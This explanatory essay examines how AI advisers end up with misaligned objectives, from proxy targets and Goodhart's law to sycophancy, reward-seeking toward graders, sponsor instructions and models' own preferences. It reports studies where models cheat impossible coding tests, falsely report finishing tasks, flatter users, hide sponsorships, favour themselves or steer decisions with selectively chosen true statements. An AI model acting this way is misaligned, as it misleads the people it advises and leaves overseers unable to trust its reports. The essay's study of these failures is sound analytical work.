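|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
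| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. None of the retrained algorithms achieved this.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

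Changing only the prediction target is close to the retraining experiment the clinic would need to trace a fee's influence. Whether the original objective was misaligned depends on what the hospital wanted. Future cost is a defensible target because the programme was partly meant to save money. But the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard its objective was misaligned, though nobody seems to have intended the misalignment.

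Routine checks could easily have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured stand-in for need. Doctors' judgement did not make up for it either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9%.

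### Goodhart's law

Cost was a flawed measure of need from the start. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how a measure can also become less useful because people select by it. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with a simple model:

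M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the true value to the decision-maker, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them.

Suppose the developer of the clinic's adviser has 100 versions of it and keeps the one with the highest user ratings. G and ξ vary independently across versions, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The top rating will average about 3.55, but the true value of that version will average only about 1.77. If the developer could select by true value, the chosen version would average 2.51.

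These figures take three steps. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages 2.51. M is the sum of two such quantities, so it has a variance of 2, and its largest value averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of M's variance comes from G, so on average half of the top rating does too. With means of zero, the general rule is

expected G for a given M = M × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)]

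Selection has turned random error into bias. The discrepancy averages zero across all 100 versions, but 1.77 for the version the developer keeps. A second round of ratings with new users would correct the discrepancy if it came from luck in the first round, but not if it comes from a feature of the version itself, such as a confident tone that users like whether or not the advice is good.

Selecting by ratings still helped, because a version chosen at random would have had a true value of 0 on average. With 10,000 versions to choose from, the top rating would average about 5.45 and that version's true value about 2.72. As the number of versions increases, the gap grows, but the advice keeps getting better. If discrepancies really are normal and independent of true value, the developer should discount the ratings but keep selecting by them.

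### When further optimisation does harm

A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, most values are modest but a few are enormous, and those few can change the result completely.

Suppose each version's true quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A version's rating equals its quality, except that one version in 1,000 has a feature that adds between 100 and 1,000 points, whatever its quality. The developer again keeps the version with the highest rating.

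| Versions tried | Chance that at least one has the feature | Average quality of the top-rated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5.1 |

A moderate search works very well, but a large one almost always finds the feature, and the clinic then gets advice hardly better than a randomly chosen version would give. The average top rating rises all the way down the table, so the developer gets no warning from it.

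El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for standard distributions. In two of their cases, true value lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is independent of it. If the discrepancy has an exponential distribution, the true value of the selected options rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. If the discrepancy follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, true value rises and then drops sharply to what it would have been with no selection.

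Under the power law, the measure can even point the wrong way among the highest-scoring options. Suppose the developer makes a shortlist of every option that scores above some high threshold m. A bad option needs a larger discrepancy than a good one to get onto the list, and power-law discrepancies that pass a high bar tend to pass it by a wide margin. For options with true value g, the average score on the shortlist is

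m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

where β controls how quickly the tail thins out. With m = 10 and β = 3.5, worthless options (g = 0) average 16.7, while the best possible ones (g = 1) average 16.0.

A high overall correlation between M and G is therefore weak reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when discrepancies are heavy-tailed, it can be counterproductive to keep less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. The threshold is only a rough warning, because in their example where true value was also heavy-tailed, the harm began under much stricter selection. When true value has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the measure remains an excellent guide.

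They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. The measure underestimated this shift but still correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this toy model as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows how a measure that looks good in testing can fail once advice changes the person receiving it.

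The assumption that discrepancy is independent of true value is convenient but often doubtful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it, and classify the outcomes by what happens to true value as selection by the measure becomes extreme:

| Case | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and true value approaches its maximum |
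| Benign | The measure's correlation with true value fades among the top options, but true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, the example with normal distributions is benign. The power-law example is weak because true value falls only to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called that example strong because of the negative correlation.

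In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, the largest discrepancies tend to occur in the options with the lowest true value, so selecting for a high score selects bad options. A thinner tail makes true value fall faster in this example, so the thickness of the tail alone does not determine how much harm to expect. This kind of dependence seems plausible for advice, since flattery may gain the most approval when the truth is most unwelcome, which may be when someone most needs to hear it.

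Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, so the development of general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The premise is convincing when a developer sees only the measure. But a clinic that follows up its patients has some information about the advice's true value, and could notice the advice getting worse, though only after the decline had begun.

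### Over-optimising a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. They studied *reward models*, which predict people's preferences and supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised the answers of GPT-3 models against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. To optimise the answers, they used either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

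For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

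"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that independent normal noise cannot explain the decline in true value, because true value would then keep rising with the score. The cause must have been closer to the harmful cases. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. A penalty for moving too far from the original model only had the same effect as stopping the optimisation early.

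The experiment used models that are now very old, and the "true" score came from another model. It is good evidence that over-optimisation can happen in language models, but it doesn't show where the true score would peak under today's training methods.

### Approval as the measure

*Sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear, can arise when developers train a model on human approval, even if none of them wants it to flatter. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them, training will reward agreement. A comparison shows which answer someone preferred but not why, as *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out, so the reward for agreement is hard to filter out.

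Suppose the doctor tells the clinic's system which treatment seems better before asking for its advice. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, an adviser that always agrees is also right 80% of the time. An adviser with the same accuracy whose errors were independent of the doctor's would be more useful. The two would agree in 68% of cases, and when they agreed they would be right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). When they disagreed, the doctor would know to look again. Agreement from the sycophantic adviser gives the doctor no new information about the patient, but it may well make the doctor more confident.

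*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) examined sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. It first compared the answers of 11 AI models with those of people. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. When members of an online forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side about half the time.

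About 2,400 people then took part in three experiments. Some imagined themselves in a conflict and read a model's response, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. In each experiment, some people received sycophantic responses and others received less agreeable ones. The sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. But people rated these responses as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

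The experiments measured what people intended to do after one interaction and did not follow their relationships afterwards. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right not to apologise. The ratings are still worrying because a developer optimising for them, or for repeat use, would have chosen the sycophantic model. Either objective would be misaligned if users would, on reflection, rather hear that they were wrong. Someone who wants only reassurance gets what they asked for, although the other person in the conflict may suffer.

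### Siding with the grader

An AI adviser is often shaped by the approval of someone other than its user. It could learn to serve the *grader*, the person or system that scored its answers in training, even when this conflicts with what its users want.

A model's ordinary behaviour reveals little about whether it is trying to satisfy its grader or its user, since the same answer usually satisfies both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which its behaviour favoured. Versions from later in the run more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

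All the versions came from the same run, which makes it easier to attribute the change to reinforcement learning. The run had no safety training, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often released models behave this way. In the clinic, an adviser can learn to please graders without flattering the doctor. If graders had rewarded recommendations that cite an official guideline, it might recommend the treatment whose guideline is easier to quote, even to a doctor who had asked for the best option for an unusual patient.

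### Errors that reviewers miss

More careful reviewing may not fully solve this problem, because training can select for mistakes in reviewers' blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make this argument about using AI agents for AI safety research. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If training rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

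A calculation shows how this could happen in the clinic. Suppose that out of 100 recommendations, 10 contain an obvious mistake and another 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle mistakes | 10 | 9 |
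| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 10 | 8.2 |

The adviser now makes half as many mistakes as before. The reviewers see an 82% drop in mistakes, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. They used to catch half of all mistakes and now catch fewer than one in five. If they also prefer some subtly wrong answers to the correct ones, for example because the wrong answers are simpler, training could make those mistakes more common than they were at the start.

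Here, reviewers can check every case and still miss the same mistakes, so the problem differs from that of an adviser that behaves well only in the cases people check. It also requires no hidden plan, and Bowkis and colleagues expect it to arise even if AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

Their paper is an argument and does not measure how strong the effect is. They cite test results showing that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These results show that models can appear to succeed at tasks that are impossible. But researchers caught these failures, so the results are only indirect evidence about failures that go unnoticed.

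In medicine, unlike in the research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, patients' outcomes eventually provide a check on advice that does not depend on whether the advice looked right. The check is slow and noisy, and the clinic never sees what would have happened on a different treatment. It is still useful, because an adviser trained on reviewers' approval cannot score better on it merely by making bad advice look better.

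### Putting the right objective into training

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the apparent solution, training the system on exactly what the decision-maker cares about, can backfire even when the developer knows that objective precisely.

The main example is a system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far worse than a false alarm, so suppose it is 99 times as bad. A common approach is to build this ratio into the *loss function*, the formula that training is designed to minimise, by giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. The alternative is to train the system without the weights, so that it learns to estimate the probability of pneumonia, and then apply the ratio to its estimates.

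Autor and colleagues trained models both ways, five times each, and scored them all with the 99-to-1 weights. Adjusting afterwards reduced the average loss by 7% for pneumonia. It also did better for three other chest conditions and in two tests with everyday images, where the weights favoured cats or maple trees.

The effect on final decisions was smaller. The average score for pneumonia, which credits correct classifications according to their weight, rose from 0.292 to 0.309. Scores for two of the other chest conditions did not differ. The adjustment was essential, because without it a model trained without weights did worse by the weighted standard than one trained with them.

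The explanation is that a loss function does two jobs. It determines which answer the system should give in view of what it has learned, and it also determines how much the system gains by learning more. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the best output under 99-to-1 weights is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

With the weights, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Because these outputs are so close, training does little to teach the system to tell the two patients apart. Without weights, the best outputs are 10% and 50%, so the difference between the patients matters much more in training. The doctor can then apply the ratio by treating anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1%.

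These experiments used image classifiers, and the result may not carry over to language models that give open-ended advice. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might work better in some settings.

Their result is consistent with the health-cost case, where changing the target worked. Cost was the wrong thing to predict, and adjusting the weights later could not have turned an accurate prediction of cost into an accurate prediction of need. In the pneumonia example, the system predicts the right thing either way, and the question is when to account for how much each mistake matters. For the clinic, this favours a system that estimates the chances of recovery and of side effects on A and on B, and lets the doctor and patient decide how much a side effect should count. They could then change that weight for a patient who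 especially dreads the side effect, without retraining the model.

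## Objectives that serve someone other than the person advised

Some AI advisers favour an outcome because somebody wants them to, whereas nobody seems to have intended the health-cost algorithm to pass over sicker patients. A company can design a product or train a model to serve its own interests, and an organisation that deploys a model can write an interest into the model's standing instructions. A model can also acquire a consistent preference among options during training and follow it when giving advice, although nobody told it to.

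### Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records, and tens of thousands of health professionals used it. Some of its revenue came from drug companies, which paid for alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. In 2016, a maker of extended-release opioids paid for alerts about pain. These details come from the *Statement of Facts* (2020) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, which Practice Fusion accepted as true. Prosecutors called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X", but a Vermont reporter, Brouwer, identified it as Purdue Pharma in *Criminal Conspiracy Alleged By Vermont Prosecutors Involved Purdue Pharma*.

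Doctors had begun to prescribe lower doses of opioids as the dangers became better known, which worried the drug company. In early talks, the company and Practice Fusion discussed screening patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped that idea and developed alerts to increase sales. A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alerts would gain the drug company 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The drug company agreed to pay $815,100 for the alerts and $144,600 for an analysis of past data.

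The alerts followed simple rules. One prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. Another suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had chronic pain or had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months. The last prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and opioids, with the extended-release kind named in brackets. The sponsor's marketers had asked for the opioid entry. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved it.

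The menu presented all the options as equal, although accepted medical practice favored some over others. While the companies were designing the alerts, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines that recommended non-opioid treatments over opioids for chronic pain and advised doctors who did start a patient on opioids to begin with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read the guidelines and left the recommendations out. The menu therefore offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid or whose pain was not severe.

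The objective did not appear in the contract, which stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the sponsor's products. Practice Fusion also kept its sales forecast out of the written proposal so that staff could go through it with the client in person. The objective was much easier to see in internal emails and in the choice of which alert to build. An alert that screened for abuse risk would also have helped doctors, but it would not have served the sponsor.

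The alerts ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. After the first few months, Practice Fusion gave the sponsor a presentation showing that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest figure for any treatment compared. Those patients may already have been harder to treat, but the result gave neither company a medical reason to continue.

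Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the alerts changed prescribing, because a doctor who sees more patients in pain would also see more pain alerts. But Practice Fusion accepted that the alerts had led to additional prescriptions of the sponsor's drugs.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was criminal fines and forfeiture, and the rest was civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had misrepresented what its software could do. The company admitted only the opioid scheme, so the other claims remain allegations. The agreement required an independent body to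 approve any sponsored alert before the company used it. Prosecutors later accused the company of violating the agreement, and the two sides resolved that dispute, according to *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

Doctors could compare Practice Fusion's menu with the guidelines, but a language model trained to serve the same interest would have no menu to check. A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has deliberately trained it to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, and it conceals this from the people who rely on it. Looking for a secret loyalty usually means auditing the model itself.

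### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Writing an instruction is much easier than training a model. Suppose the clinic's manager adds a line to the system's instructions asking it to favour treatment A because of the supply contract. The model stays the same, and its developer may never find out. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models respond to such requests.

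Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests on a flight-booking assistant. In its instructions, they told the model that some airlines paid the booking company a commission and suggested that it prioritise those airlines' flights. The model could still recommend other flights, which were much cheaper. They tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a general preference for one airline could not explain the results.

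To decide what counted as serving the company, they used the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation (be truthful, informative, relevant and clear) and US rules against deceptive advertising. This gave them seven situations in which a response that benefits the company breaks at least one of Grice's rules.

| Situation | Response that favours the sponsor | How often |
|---|---|---|
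| The user asks which of two flights to take | Recommends the sponsored flight at almost twice the price | Over 50% for 18 of 23 models; Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| The user asks to book with an airline that is not a sponsor | Brings up a sponsored flight anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both flights | Describes the sponsored one more favourably | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus 4% or less |
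| The model brings up a sponsored flight | Does not mention the sponsorship | Average 65%; GPT-5.1 89%, Claude 4.5 Opus 98% |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Leaves out the price | Average 21%; Qwen 3 Next 24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| The user asks for help with a maths problem | Solves it but also advertises a study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The user is in financial trouble | Suggests a sponsored payday lender | Over 60% for every model shown except Claude 4.5 Opus, at 0–1% |

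The models rarely made false statements, and Wu and colleagues found none about the price, duration or stopovers of either flight. They used another model to judge whether responses left out prices or sponsorships, and the resulting figures do not establish why this information was missing.

A model's result in one situation did not reliably predict its results in the others. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the payday lender, but when it brought up a sponsored flight, it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study service but suggested the lender in 71% of cases. A clinic that wanted to know how its system handled the supply contract would have to test that directly.

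The customer's apparent wealth also made a difference. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The flights were otherwise equivalent, so even rich customers gained nothing from paying more, though one could defend some of the difference because a high fare hurts them less.

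Wu and colleagues then varied the customer's wealth and the commission rate, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to what the choice costs the customer, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. Most models had a high baseline and responded to the customer's costs. They responded less consistently to the commission, and for several models γ was close to zero. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate.

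The advice may have depended on the sponsor even if γ is small. The models could favour a sponsor because they were asked to, regardless of how much it paid. In the clinic, raising the fee on A from 1% to 20% might then leave the advice unchanged, while moving the sponsorship from A to B in a swap test could reverse it.

An advisory system includes its instructions. If those lead it to recommend a flight at twice the price, the system has a misaligned objective from the customer's point of view, even if the model is only doing as it was told. Whether the model was following instructions does matter when deciding who deserves the blame. These models were, to a degree, but the wide variation between them shows that the instruction left them room to do otherwise.

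Adding an instruction to serve the user may not cancel an instruction that favors someone else. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often at rates above 90%. The clinic would therefore need to test whether adding "put the patient first" cancels the line about the supply contract.

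Users may have a better remedy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and added a user request for a table, about thirty tokens (word fragments) long. The request removed the sponsored-recommendation effect on every model tested, except when the product was harmful, like the payday loan. This is encouraging for a doctor who can ask for A and B side by side, but less useful to someone in financial trouble who doesn't know what to compare the loan with. It also wouldn't correct an adviser whose training had distorted the figures in the table.

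Wu and colleagues introduced the sponsor's interest only through instructions, and the flights in their test differed mainly in price. The newest models they tested date from late 2025. The exact rates will not carry over to current models or to medical advice, but a clinic can run the same test on whatever system it uses.

### What AI companies promise about advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheaper "Go" subscription. By August, it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the advertisements do not influence answers. The company labels them as sponsored, places them apart from the answer, and chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements.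 It does not allow advertisements near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

This arrangement differs from the one Wu and colleagues tested, in which the model itself had information about the sponsor and wrote the recommendation. Their figures for GPT-5.1 are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT's advertisements. If OpenAI keeps to its policy, an advertiser cannot change the answer.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people can trust an answer that a sponsor has influenced. A more useful test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions with different advertisers in place and compare the answers.

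Anthropic has chosen to keep Claude free of advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out both sponsored links beside a conversation and paid influence on the answers. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising can explore stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell.

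Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers create a problem, because they reward the company for keeping people in conversation, and the most helpful conversation may be a short one. Time spent in conversation is another stand-in measure, and it can do harm even if advertisers never influence the answers. The argument is good, but it also applies to subscriptions. A company funded by them profits when users come back, and people were more willing to return to the sycophantic models in the experiments on personal conflicts. Anthropic leaves open the possibility of changing its position and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

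Both statements concern what the companies do in their own services. A booking company or clinic that builds an adviser on someone else's model writes its own instructions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that websites should be accountable for how their chatbots behave.

### Advice that follows a model's own preferences

A model may consistently favour some options over others even with no sponsor and no instruction. Here, *preference* means a pattern in the model's choices, in the same "as-if" sense as *objective*. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether such preferences affect the advice people get.

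The researchers took 72 entities that someone might donate to and asked five leading models which they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs. They turned each model's answers into a ranking, and also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so the answers were far from arbitrary.

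In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to donate to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the amounts the models recommended correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences in either case.

All five models also refused more often when a choice involved an entity they ranked low. For three of them, the reasons differed with rank as well. When these models refused to advise on an entity in their top quarter, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision. For entities in the bottom quarter, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often cited neutrality or something else. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model would have handled another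 charity differently.

These correlations are very high, but they don't on their own show that the advice is misaligned. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model with sensible views about charities should answer them similarly. The advice is misaligned only where the model's ranking departs from what the user cares about. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the user understood the decision was subjective, which reduced refusals but may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), AI advice had no measurable effect on how much people gave.

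The study does establish that someone who asks for neutral help with a donation will get advice that closely follows a ranking they have never seen. If the clinic's model ranked the maker of A above the maker of B, its advice on a close call between the two might follow that ranking, and there would be no contract or instruction for the doctor to find.

Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models performed better when the benefit went to entities they preferred. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. Where there was a difference, it was under one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required several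 steps.

### Models that favour themselves

A company that sells an AI model has an interest in what that model recommends when someone asks which model to buy. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight widely used models to test whether they favour themselves.

In the basic experiment, a model had to put one of two model names next to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each paired their own name with the pleasant words and a rival's with the unpleasant ones in 87% to 98% of cases. But the preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through the API. That version lacked the system prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, and without such cues it could mistake itself for Claude.

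This let Lehr and colleagues change only the model's apparent identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of cases when they told it that it was ChatGPT, but in 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less, from favouring itself over GPT 99% of the time to 56%. The effect even appeared with a made-up rival called Kingo, which the models could not have learned about in training.

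The preference changed with the assigned identity, so it can't simply reflect a belief that one product is better. To check whether the models were only playing an assigned role, the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference did not change.

Matching words with names is very different from giving advice, and these models are now old. But Lehr and colleagues found the same tendency when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology that had some connection to the model. If the clinic asked its system whether to renew the subscription or switch to a competitor, the clinic would have good reason to hide both products' names.

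### Whether stated preferences drive other behaviour

Models' stated preferences may matter less than they appear to if models work no harder for the charities they rank highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined this "utility–behavior gap" in seven models. The researchers first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings predicted 94% of new choices on average.

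Next, they gave the models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each task was part of an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two pieces without seeing the prize.

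The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The judges could recognise better work, since entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons against entries written without one. Consequences could still affect the models' work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only about 40% of comparisons against entries written with no outcome attached.

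Commenters on the discussion page *Do LLMs have desires* questioned whether lives would realistically be at stake in an essay contest. A model might reasonably treat the prize as irrelevant and write as it normally would. The reply was that a more realistic set-up might hint to the model what the researchers want to see. Both points seem right, so the result is good evidence that preferences do not automatically act as incentives, but weaker evidence that they never do.

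The gap is also less reassuring for advice than for other work. For a model to write a better essay when a cause it favours benefits, its preference has to affect a task on a different subject. A recommendation is a choice between options, so a preference can affect it directly. This would explain why Slama and colleagues found strong effects on donation advice and almost none on reading questions. A model could therefore lean towards A whenever a doctor asks which to prescribe, yet get the same excellent scores on the clinic's medical exams whether the money went to the maker of A or of B.

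## How an adviser can steer a decision without saying anything false

The flight-booking assistants promoted expensive sponsored flights while rarely saying anything false, so checking their facts would not have exposed the problem. *Steering* means shaping advice to move the decision towards the adviser's interest, and an adviser can do it just by choosing which true things to say and how to say them. Economists have studied this since long before chatbots, and some of their models show that it can work even on a decision-maker who knows exactly what the adviser is trying to achieve.

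### Choosing what to mention and how to put it

Suppose the clinic's system favours treatment A, but a newer treatment the doctor has never heard of would be best for this patient. The system can compare A with treatment B accurately and in detail, and never mention the newer one. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) works out when hiding options benefits an assistant whose objective differs from its user's. If the user knows nothing about the hidden options, the assistant gains most by showing only the option it prefers. If the user can tell how good the hidden options are on average, and will go elsewhere when they are better than every option shown, the assistant gains nothing by hiding them. A doctor who keeps up with new treatments is therefore harder to steer this way than a patient who asks a chatbot.

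The system can also mention every treatment but leave out an awkward fact, such as that A makes one patient in ten dizzy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes economic models in which advisers can withhold information but not lie from those in which they can say anything. When advisers can't lie, withholding a figure can make the doctor suspect it. If the doctor knows that the system has a figure for dizziness, silence suggests that the figure is bad. An adviser with a middling figure then does better to report it, which makes silence look even worse, and in the simplest models advisers end up disclosing everything. But this only happens if the doctor knows what the system could have reported. A three-sentence explanation leaves out nearly everything about a treatment, so the doctor has little reason to infer anything from one missing side effect.

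The order of options matters because a doctor with ten minutes per patient may stop at the first acceptable treatment on a list of five. Online shops have long had a reason to exploit this. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) notes that they may rank products by expected revenue, which can produce a different order from the one that is best for the customer.

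Framing can make two equally effective treatments look different. A drug that cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% halves the risk and also lowers it by one percentage point. If A and B both have this effect, the system could use the first description for A and the second for B. Subtler wording may matter too. *Methods · experimental economics × LLM agents* describes a chatbot that explains the rules of an economic experiment to its participants. The researchers count it as an error if the chatbot introduces a word such as "risk" that the neutral instructions avoid, because any wording that suggests a way of thinking about the decision can bias it.

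The system can express more confidence in one treatment than the other without misstating the evidence for either. It might write that a trial of 4,000 patients supports A, and that B can also help, although individual results vary. The doctor would not learn that B's trial was just as large, or that results also vary with A. In Dworczak and Smolin's economic model, a misaligned adviser can do more harm by sending very confident reports when the decision-maker reacts more sharply to them. Their remedy limits how far any report can move the decision.

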